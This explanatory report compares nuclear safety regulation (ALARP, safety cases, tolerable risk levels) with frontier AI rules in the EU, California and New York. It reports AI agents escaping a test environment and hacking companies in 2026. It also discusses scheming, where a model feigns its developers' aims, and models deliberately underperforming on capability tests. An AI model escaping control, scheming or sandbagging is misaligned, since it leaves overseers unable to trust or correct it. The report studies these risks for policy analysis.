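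Germany reversed that extension almost immediately after the Fukushima accident. About 250,000 people joined protests across the country, the government took eight older reactors offline, and by May 2011 it had returned to the 2022 deadline. Jarvis and colleagues point out that German reactors had become neither more dangerous nor more expensive to run. The German case is therefore much better evidence than the American one that an accident can destroy an industry's political support. In a 2015 survey, 81% of German residents still favoured the closures.

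Support for the closures was hard to justify by the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the closures, at $12 billion a year, would have been worthwhile only if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of a $750 billion accident over 21 years. At €3 billion a year, the bottom of their later range of cost estimates, the required chance would still be about 9%. The worldwide accident rate they cite implies a chance of 1% or less for Germany's share of the world's reactors.

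Other governments reacted differently to the same accident. China, India and Russia kept their plans to expand nuclear power, and the United States licensed the two new reactors at Vogtle in February 2012. By 2022, South Korea had suspended its own phase-out because of worries about energy security, according to Deschenes. An accident doesn't always bring a harsh or lasting reaction. The reaction to this one was strongest in Japan, where it happened, and in countries such as Germany that already had a large anti-nuclear movement.

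### The opposite lesson for AI

If accidents can turn the public against a whole industry, AI companies may benefit from rules that prevent an early disaster. Just Security warns that "AI's Chernobyl moment", perhaps a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a biological weapon made with a model's help, could turn the public against AI and lead governments to pass restrictive rules that hold back innovation.

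The essay also opposes heavy regulation before such an event and calls the European Union's rules overly burdensome. It recommends that the government keep enough technical experts to test advanced models, set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, and agree with companies in advance on who does what in an emergency. These measures would cost developers little, but they mostly help officials notice danger. They don't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so preventing a disaster might take more than these measures.

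Companies have a reason to want some common rules, because one company's accident can hurt all of them. Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another and urges them to regulate themselves before they suffer serious legal and reputational damage. American nuclear operators came to a similar view after the Three Mile Island accident, and within a year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

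Suppose five AI companies would each lose $20 billion in the reaction to a disaster. A safety test costs one of them $300 million and lowers the chance that its model causes the disaster by one percentage point. The company's own expected saving is $200 million, so it skips the test. But the combined expected saving for all five is $1 billion, so they would all be better off under a rule that required each company to test.

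Kierans and colleagues write that judges, lawyers and insurers told researchers that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its legal liability and make insurance easier to get. They expect individual AI developers to benefit in the same way.

Events in 2026 were an early test of whether AI incidents lead to harsh rules. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies. *‘Hit the Brakes’* (Conley, 2026) described demands for Congress to act, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause in advanced AI development. In late September, the White House announced a voluntary accord in which companies promised internal controls and outside audits. *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) complains that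 the accord has no effective means of enforcement. So far the American government has reacted mildly, but the incidents did far less damage than a major reactor accident.

### Telling the two lessons apart

Both the cost warning and the opposite lesson support cheap rules that prevent a disaster and count against expensive rules that prevent nothing. They conflict over expensive rules that make a disaster somewhat less likely, and nuclear history offers only three famous accidents for judging those rules.

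Reactors lose backup power or suffer leaks much more often than they melt down, so these smaller failures would provide more data. Researchers could compare their frequency under different regulators, and before and after a rule changes. If near misses became rarer after the expensive rules of the 1970s, the rules made reactors safer. If only the paperwork changed, the warning about regulatory costs would be stronger. For AI, the reporting system that Just Security proposes could allow a similar comparison between countries with strict and loose rules.

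Good rules also may not protect the companies that follow them. German operators lost their reactors because of the Fukushima accident, which happened in Japan under a different regulator. If the public reacted to an AI accident in the same way, strict rules in one country would give its developers little protection from a backlash caused by a careless company elsewhere. The argument for early rules would then depend on how many countries adopted them.

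Finally, someone would have to estimate how much a rule lowers the chance of disaster. In the example of the five companies, the $300 million test is worth its cost to the industry only if it lowers that chance by at least 0.3 percentage points. A government would also count the harm to the victims, so it could reasonably require a test that lowers the chance by less.

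## What safety cases and ALARP would demand of AI developers

The warning from nuclear power applies to AI only if AI rules would share the features that made reactor rules expensive. Those features include an open-ended duty to reduce risk, official approval before a project can operate, and standards of good practice that rise whenever one company does more than required. Some researchers have proposed safety cases for AI that could introduce all of these, but the laws governments have passed so far contain few of them.

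### An early proposal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out one of the first detailed proposals. A developer would write a safety case for each frontier model before a major decision, such as releasing it. An internal team or an outside auditor would review the case, and the company's board or a regulator would decide. The reviewer would assume the model is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it isn't.

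The paper includes a sketch of a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. The developer sets an objective that the model must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It then argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause one. Experts help set "red lines", meaning abilities that a model would need before it could do serious harm, and the developer tests whether the model has crossed any. The evidence includes the test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release. The sketch allows for one year of improvement from better prompts and software tools. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

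Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim it would be adequate even for near-term models. But the one-year allowance shows why regulators couldn't copy the nuclear timetable. ONR's assessment of a new reactor design can take up to four years, and an AI safety case would be out of date long before such a review ended.

A developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do harm once the model becomes capable of it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have to argue that safeguards prevent this, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

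Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with fixed rules. Rules are often cheaper for companies to follow, but the regulators who write them know less about AI models than the developers do. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI partly because only a handful of well-funded companies would have to produce them.

### Objections from safety engineers

Safety engineers at the University of York want AI developers to stay closer to established practice. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose an argument that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". "Balanced" means that developers should reduce risk proportionately, without unjustified harm to other values such as fairness and human autonomy. They expect more detailed arguments and evidence when a system is more critical, novel or uncertain. They would also examine the whole system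 around a model, including other software and the people who use it.

One of their examples is an AI system on a satellite that looks for wildfires. It must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres, and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. Its false alarms must not exceed the current alert service's average of 52 a month. The developer can use these numbers to judge when the system is good enough. Critics of ALARP say nuclear companies lack such a standard. Similar requirements would be much harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, because people use it for so many different tasks.

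Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice. Engineers maintain a safety case throughout a system's life, but AI researchers have mostly written about release, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but the test is only part of their evidence. They call an engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its design.

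AI developers who followed this advice would have to justify their choice of training data and methods as well as their final tests. This would mean more work and perhaps give regulators more occasions to object. But it could prevent some of the waste seen in nuclear construction, where new demands often came after builders had finished the work. Developers lose less work if they learn of a problem while planning a model than after months of training.

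*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also rejects a suggestion that regulators turn successful safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. But without such standards, AI developers could end up as unsure as British nuclear companies about when they have done enough.

### Promises and contracts

Most AI companies that use safety cases do so voluntarily. By late 2024, according to Buhl and colleagues, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling dangerous capabilities, and four had done so. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case concerns one model in one setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, studies safety cases, and its researchers have published sample arguments.

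A customer can also demand a safety case by contract. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires. A developer can avoid that requirement by not selling to the ministry, so a contract is less likely than a licensing law to raise costs for a whole industry.

### What the law requires in late 2026

No AI law in force in the European Union, California, New York or Britain requires the developer of a frontier model to get a safety case approved before release.

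The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

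The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of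 models. But the section doesn't state how much risk is acceptable or require anyone outside the company to approve a release. These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm MoFo.

If a company voluntarily promises in its framework to produce a safety case for certain models, SB 53 can make that promise a legal duty. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Requirements under SB 53 can therefore loosen as easily as they tighten, unlike requirements under the nuclear ratchet. The legal duty also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. But each framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so precautions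 that a few companies take could gradually become normal for all of them.

The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains why legislators left so much to the companies. AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench bad policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose it, and gives officials evidence for later rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point and notes that Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too.

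California's next rules may be much stricter. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that the state released in November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Adopting all this would bring AI regulation much closer to nuclear regulation. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law currently sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A recent law creates state-recognised auditors, but companies don't have to use them.

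New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, explains that legislators amended it in March 2026 to resemble California's law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

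For anyone worried about a ratchet, the most important difference is that New York's financial regulator may write further rules "as needed", while California's law gives its agency no such broad power. A short law can lead to a lot of regulation if an agency can keep adding to it, as happened with American reactor guides in the 1970s. State rules could also disappear, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT regards both states' laws as likely targets.

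Britain, where ALARP originated, has no comparable law for frontier models and therefore has fewer specific rules for frontier AI than California does. Its general health and safety duty applies to AI companies because they are employers, but it doesn't require them to submit a safety case for a model.

| | British nuclear sites | European Union | California | New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
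| Does an official have to approve first? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The operator and ONR, within legal dose limits | The developer, subject to Commission orders | The developer | The developer |
| How could the rules tighten most easily? | Inspectors expect better practice | The Commission demands more from individual companies | Legislators pass a new law | The financial regulator adds rules |

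### A ban or a pile of paper

The objection to safety cases is much stronger when applied to a law requiring an approved case for every frontier model. Reactor designers can list the ways a core might lose its cooling and calculate what would happen in each. An AI developer would have to argue that a model won't behave dangerously in any of the situations that millions of users might create, and even a million harmless answers don't prove that the next one will be harmless. Requiring proof would therefore amount to a ban, because no developer could provide it. If the regulator accepted less, developers might hire people to write long documents justifying what they were going to do anyway.

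In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies were unlikely to produce convincing safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts and could do almost all intellectual work. His standard was that a company must show that its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, over the company's whole lifetime, was around 0.25% or less. He thought companies had less than a 20% chance of meeting this standard if they built such AI within four years.

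One obstacle is security, since the company would have to protect its model from the best hackers of the most powerful governments. Another is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Greenblatt thought that even unusually favourable evidence might only reduce the probability of scheming to about 3%. To get from there to a 0.25% risk of catastrophe, the developer would need further evidence or safeguards that reduced the risk by a factor of

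3 / 0.25 = 12.

He doubted that existing methods could do this reliably for such capable systems.

Greenblatt didn't expect companies to stop when they failed, because a pause could last for years and a company could lose its place at the frontier. He also thought that a relatively careful company often shouldn't pause alone, because less careful competitors would continue, and the careful company could use its own AI to reduce the danger from theirs. He saw more value in research that could produce clear evidence of danger than in tests that wouldn't change anyone's decision if a model failed them.

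Greenblatt's argument is good evidence against relying on voluntary safety cases, but weaker evidence against requiring them by law. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would stop its domestic rivals too. Greenblatt set aside a compulsory pause for everyone because he thought it unlikely. His conclusion also depends on the risk limit, since he considered a safety case for a 5% risk more feasible, though still difficult.

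A ban might also be the right outcome. Critics of nuclear regulation can cite decades of records showing that reactors kill very few people per unit of electricity, but no such record exists for AI that surpasses human experts. If a developer can't show that its model has less than, say, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, delaying it may be worth the lost benefits.

The complaint about paperwork has some support from older industries. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. They cite the official review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise. Buhl and colleagues note that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but practitioners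 aren't impartial, since they write safety cases for a living.

Greenblatt complained that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risk throughout development, so his complaint applies only to badly made safety cases. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that safety cases are useless paperwork, but it doesn't help a developer who collects evidence for years and still can't rule out scheming.

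### Letting the developer choose

Defenders also argue that developers can choose how to control a risk, so a safety case doesn't require proof of perfect behaviour. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone that uses AI to keep itself stable. Engineers can add a monitor that blocks commands for sudden changes of direction before they reach the propellers. This makes the drone safer even if the AI sometimes makes mistakes, and the drone's makers may have less to prove about the AI itself.

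*Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies similar reasoning to a model that might help with weapons of mass destruction. The developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some users will get around the refusals, so the developer adds another safeguard, records the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. The paper also cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could use a result like this in a safety case without claiming that the model never schemes.

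The effort should also depend on the danger. A model that crosses none of the red lines needs a much simpler argument than one that could plan a cyberattack. Buhl and colleagues divide the extra cost into managing risks to a high standard and documenting that work. A company that already keeps its safety promises would pay mostly for documentation, which shared templates could make cheaper. Costs would rise most for companies that had been doing too little, but their added spending would probably also improve safety the most.

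However, the freedom to choose a method helps only if at least one method works. The developer of a mildly dangerous model might have several good safeguards to choose from. The developer of the most dangerous model might have none that it could defend, yet a rule that scales with risk requires the most evidence from that developer.

Proportionality also depends on the people who apply the rule, as the nearly worthless air filters in Hitachi-GE's reactor design showed. Like nuclear inspectors, AI officials could become overcautious because they hear complaints about safety failures but seldom about useful products that never came out. After OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively,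 as 高 reports, and he may well have been right.

### ALARP with AI's numbers

Suppose a safeguard for an AI model costs $100 million and guards against an event that would kill one million people. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the event would cost $10 trillion. The table below uses a disproportion factor of 10. Both the $10 million figure and the factor are assumptions, since no law applies ALARP to AI models in this way.

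| How much the safeguard lowers the probability | Expected deaths averted | Benefit | Most the developer must spend | Is the $100 million safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $1 million | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $10 million | $100 million | Only just |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $100 million | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | Yes |

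The answer depends almost entirely on the first column, and nobody has measured that probability for any AI safeguard. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 10,000, while the British dispute about the word "grossly" concerns a factor of 10 at most. If the law dropped the word and used ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the decision would change only for safeguards that lower the probability by between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000.

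A regulator could average over the possibilities. Suppose it is 99.9% confident that the safeguard lowers the probability by only 1 in 10 million, but sees a 0.1% chance that it lowers it by 1 in 1,000. The average reduction is

0.999 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1 in 1 million.

The benefit is then about $11 million, and the developer must spend up to $110 million. The safeguard becomes compulsory because of a possibility the regulator considers very unlikely.

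This would be a sensible precaution if the 0.1% came from evidence. But if it came from a guess, a regulator could justify almost any safeguard by imagining a small chance that it prevents a disaster, and the developer would have no data to dispute it. ALARP could then tighten as people thought of new dangers, much as critics of nuclear regulation fear.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a more extreme version of the problem. If there is even a negligible chance that a model will cause human extinction, a standard risk assessment seems to treat the harm as infinite. The paper suggests ALARP as a solution. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any reduction in its probability, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. ALARP therefore allows the developer to stop reducing the risk only if someone first gives extinction a finite value.

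A fixed limit on risk isn't necessarily more lenient. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. To meet the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer would have to reduce this to less than 1 in 10 million. At $10 million per death, the event would cost $10 billion, so the reduction is worth

(1/1,000,000 − 1/10,000,000) × $10 billion = $9,000 a year.

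Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend at most $90,000 a year on reducing the risk. If the only effective safeguard cost $100 million, ALARP would let the developer release the model without it, while a strict risk limit would keep the model off the market.

A developer that can't estimate a risk can't show that it falls below a strict limit such as 1 in 10 million, however many safeguards it has added. Under ALARP, the developer could at least argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution, although British practice also rules out risks it classes as unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce them.

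British companies avoid most of this arithmetic by following agreed good practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that frontier AI has no comparable established standards from which to derive safety requirements. Until such standards exist, an AI developer under an ALARP duty would have to argue from calculations like these more often than a reactor operator does, and with much less reliable numbers.

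## The levels of tolerable risk that nuclear power has and AI lacks

Nuclear regulators have published figures for the level of risk they consider intolerable and the level they consider low enough to accept. No government has set such figures for frontier AI. Critics of AI regulation can use this gap to support the warning about cost, and defenders can use it to reject the warning. Both arguments depend on where the nuclear figures came from and how much they affect regulation in practice.

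### How Britain chose its figures

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. He thought public opinion should guide such judgements, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). It distinguishes tolerating a risk, which means living with it for some benefit and expecting someone to keep reducing it, from accepting a risk, which means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is".

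HSE based its limits on risks people already ran. It set the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death, about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, faced more. For the public, HSE set a limit ten times lower, 1 in 10,000, because people living near a plant have less choice about the risk and some are unusually vulnerable. It offered no calculation for the factor of ten. The public limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a road accident. HSE put the broadly acceptable level at 1 in 1 million, roughly the risk of a fatal electric shock at home, because people don't change their behaviour to avoid risks that small.

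Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, wanted the limit on risk to the public to be 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry generally but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that they could broadly achieve it. Critics of ALARP object to this kind of reasoning, in which a regulator asks for more safety because the industry can provide it.

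A limit on each person's risk also says nothing about how many people die together. Suppose an industry had a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that killed 1 in 100 of the population at random. Each person's yearly risk would be

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,

which is just within the public limit, although the accident would kill nearly 700,000 people in Britain.

HSE therefore looked for a separate limit on large accidents. It compared nuclear power with the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where safety improvements had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. In 1988 it concluded that one considerable accident every 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. In 1992 it stopped setting a limit for the whole programme, partly because it did not know how safe future designs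 would be.

By 2001, HSE was using the three figures for individual risk well beyond nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* adds a limit for any major industrial site, where the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit is also based on Canvey Island, where ministers had judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

### The targets regulators use now

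ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) turns these ideas into targets that engineers can compare with their calculations. Most targets have an upper figure, the Basic Safety Level, and a lower one, the Basic Safety Objective. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the upper figure for a site is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower is 1 in 10 million. Other targets allow a larger radiation dose when the fault that causes it is rarer. The upper figure for a person on site is 20 millisieverts if the fault happens more than once in 1,000 years, and 500 if it happens less than once in 10,000 years.

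ONR treats the accident targets as reference levels, not legal limits, and traces them to arguments at public inquiries and to policy statements. The upper figures were once called "limits", but an operator may exceed one if it has an extremely robust ALARP case, according to *The new safety assessment principles*, the consultancy Risktec's summary of an earlier revision.

The NRC set out its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. Accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of industries for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives two more American figures. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release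 of radioactivity less than once in a million. France's figure for core damage is ten times stricter. With about 100 reactors, the American figure would still allow one damaged core per century on average.

### What made the figures usable

A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a plant meets it. For routine radiation, researchers had studied survivors of the atomic bombs and patients treated with large doses. HSE relied on this evidence for the standard estimate of cancer risk, 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert. A worker who receives 20 millisieverts in a year therefore takes on a risk of

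20 × 5/100,000 = 1/1,000,

which is the limit for workers.

Workers wear devices that record their doses, so regulators can check compliance with dose limits. Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, lists 11 doses above the old legal limit of 50 millisieverts in the national database between 1986 and 1999. After the limit fell to 20, the database recorded one breach in 2000 and none in 2001. The estimate of risk from small doses still rests on an assumption, the linear no-threshold model, but both sides of an argument can apply the same formula to the same measured dose.

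Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they estimate it with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out what would have to fail next, and estimate the chance of each failure from records of similar equipment. They multiply the chances along each sequence of failures and add up the results.

HSE gives a simplified example. The main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 attempts. The chance that both happen in a given year is

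1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,

which HSE considers remote enough, unless the same event could disable both systems.

The fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down, so the engineers must also consider what happens if the emergency water supply fails. Suppose a single emergency pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the yearly chance of losing both the normal and emergency water supplies is then 1 in 100,000. An assessor asks for a second emergency pump. If the two pumps failed independently, the chance would fall to 1 in 100 million. But if both need the same electricity supply, and it fails once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is still about 1 in 1 million. The assessor may therefore want one of the pumps to run on steam.

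Engineers examine thousands of such sequences for each design. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety report for the UK EPR reactor, compares the totals with the regulator's targets. Engineers can also use the totals to see where adding a safeguard would do little because a different sequence accounts for most of the risk.

Estimates of nuclear risk are not precise. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the signals and switched off the emergency cooling. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) could not predict how often people would misunderstand a plant this badly, though it judged that such factors would raise the likelihood of a large release by less than a factor of ten in a well-designed system. It also warned readers not to take a figure such as 1 in 1 million literally.

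### Why the method is hard to use for AI

Nuclear regulators ran into one of AI's problems when they assessed ordinary software. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wearing out like pumps, and a complex program can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. Writing a second program isn't a full solution, because programmers who work separately sometimes make similar mistakes. In 1992, HSE thought the best anyone could justifiably claim for safety software was one failure in 10,000 demands, and it insisted on a simpler backup system made of conventional hardware.

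To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure, and about 30 million to show that it fails less than once in 10 million uses. The tests must also resemble real use. Developers can reasonably assume this for a shutdown system that reads temperatures and pressures, but people who attack an AI model look for requests that its developer didn't test. The consequences of a given failure rate also depend on how often people use the system. If a model received a million dangerous requests a year and mishandled one in 10,000, it would fail 100 times a year.

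In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply their experience of safety-critical software to AI companies' safety frameworks. They point out that engineers identify hazards by studying a system in its surroundings, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it. Nobody understands in detail how such a model works either, so developers rely on methods such as random testing and simulated attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby think justify only very low confidence.

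Bloomfield and Rushby regard tolerability as a social and political question about who bears a risk and who benefits from it, so better tests would not settle how safe a model has to be. They argue that AI frameworks don't address this question in enough depth. Copying a figure for tolerable risk from another industry may not work, since people tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. Bloomfield and Rushby also report a judgement that the public's tolerance for deaths caused by self-driving cars is 100 times lower than for deaths caused by human drivers. A minor risk may also become intolerable when an AI system repeats it on a vast scale.

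### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised, or is required, to add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Suppose 100 people try to make a biological weapon each year, and each has a 1 in 1 million chance of success without AI. Suppose also that a new model raises the chance to 1 in 10,000 for anyone it helps.

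| Situation | People who try | Yearly chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Safeguards deny help to 99% of them | 100 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| The same safeguards, but more people try | 1,000 | About 1 in 500 |

The model has the same ability in the last three rows, so it crosses the same capability threshold in each, but the risk varies by a factor of 50. Developers have a practical reason to use capability thresholds, since testing what a model can do is much easier than counting future attackers or predicting how many will get past the safeguards.

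*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk that often neglects such outside factors. Safeguards then become harder to justify, because nothing connects them to a particular chance of harm. The review contrasts this with American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. It also finds that AI frameworks rarely explain how to combine several risks into one judgement about a model.

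Many developers also measure marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. In the third row of the table, the model adds about 1 in 10,000. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which for some developers is their own previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10% over the one before, each might look acceptable, but together they would multiply the risk by 2.6.

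Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after adding safeguards, and none included a process for estimating probabilities. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, but anyone can check this finding against the frameworks. They add that a test can miss an ability, particularly if the model deliberately performs badly, so a low score doesn't prove the model is below the threshold.

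Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates even when these are guesses, so that others can criticise them. Ziosi and colleagues caution that numbers can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. Both concerns are reasonable, and a company could address them by publishing a wide range and the reasoning behind it. A regulator who saw a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million would at least learn how uncertain the company was.

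### Who sets the limit for AI

Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must prove that they meet the standard. They say AI inverts this practice, because AI companies define acceptable risk for themselves. Their definitions can differ. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy was to halt development of a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. OpenAI's policy allowed it to keep developing a similar model but not to release it.

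The laws now in force still leave developers to decide how much risk is tolerable. None of the European, Californian or New York rules on frontier AI sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers who follow it must apply criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model. But developers may express the risk in words such as "moderate", which different developers may use to mean different things.

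Researchers have suggested limits for AI. The one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case is 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. ONR's lower target for accidents that kill 100 has the same frequency, so the limit is not unusually strict by nuclear standards. But AI developers have nothing comparable to the calculation, built from thousands of failure sequences, that a reactor designer can compare with the target.

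Some AI risks are easier to estimate than others. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that divides an attack into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each, and combines the results. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Cybercrime leaves records of past attacks and losses, but there is no comparable record of humans losing control of an AI system.

### The argument that rules would never stop tightening

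People who cite nuclear power as a warning can argue that AI rules would be worse than nuclear ones. British nuclear inspectors normally stop asking for improvements once a risk is low enough. If a law required AI developers to keep reducing risk without setting a level that counts as low enough, officials could always ask for another safeguard.

American history gives this some support. Costs rose steeply for reactors begun between 1966 and the mid-1970s, well before the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. The $1,000 threshold of 1975 applied only to routine emissions, so regulators had no agreed figure for when a reactor was safe enough against accidents. But reactor orders had collapsed by 1986, so nobody can tell whether adopting the goals earlier would have kept costs down.

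British experience suggests that a floor restrains regulators less than the argument assumes. The ALARP duty still applies below it, and HSE lets public concern override risk estimates. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the floor, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were avoiding simple safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historic risk was low. A floor can also change, as Britain's dose levels did in 2006.

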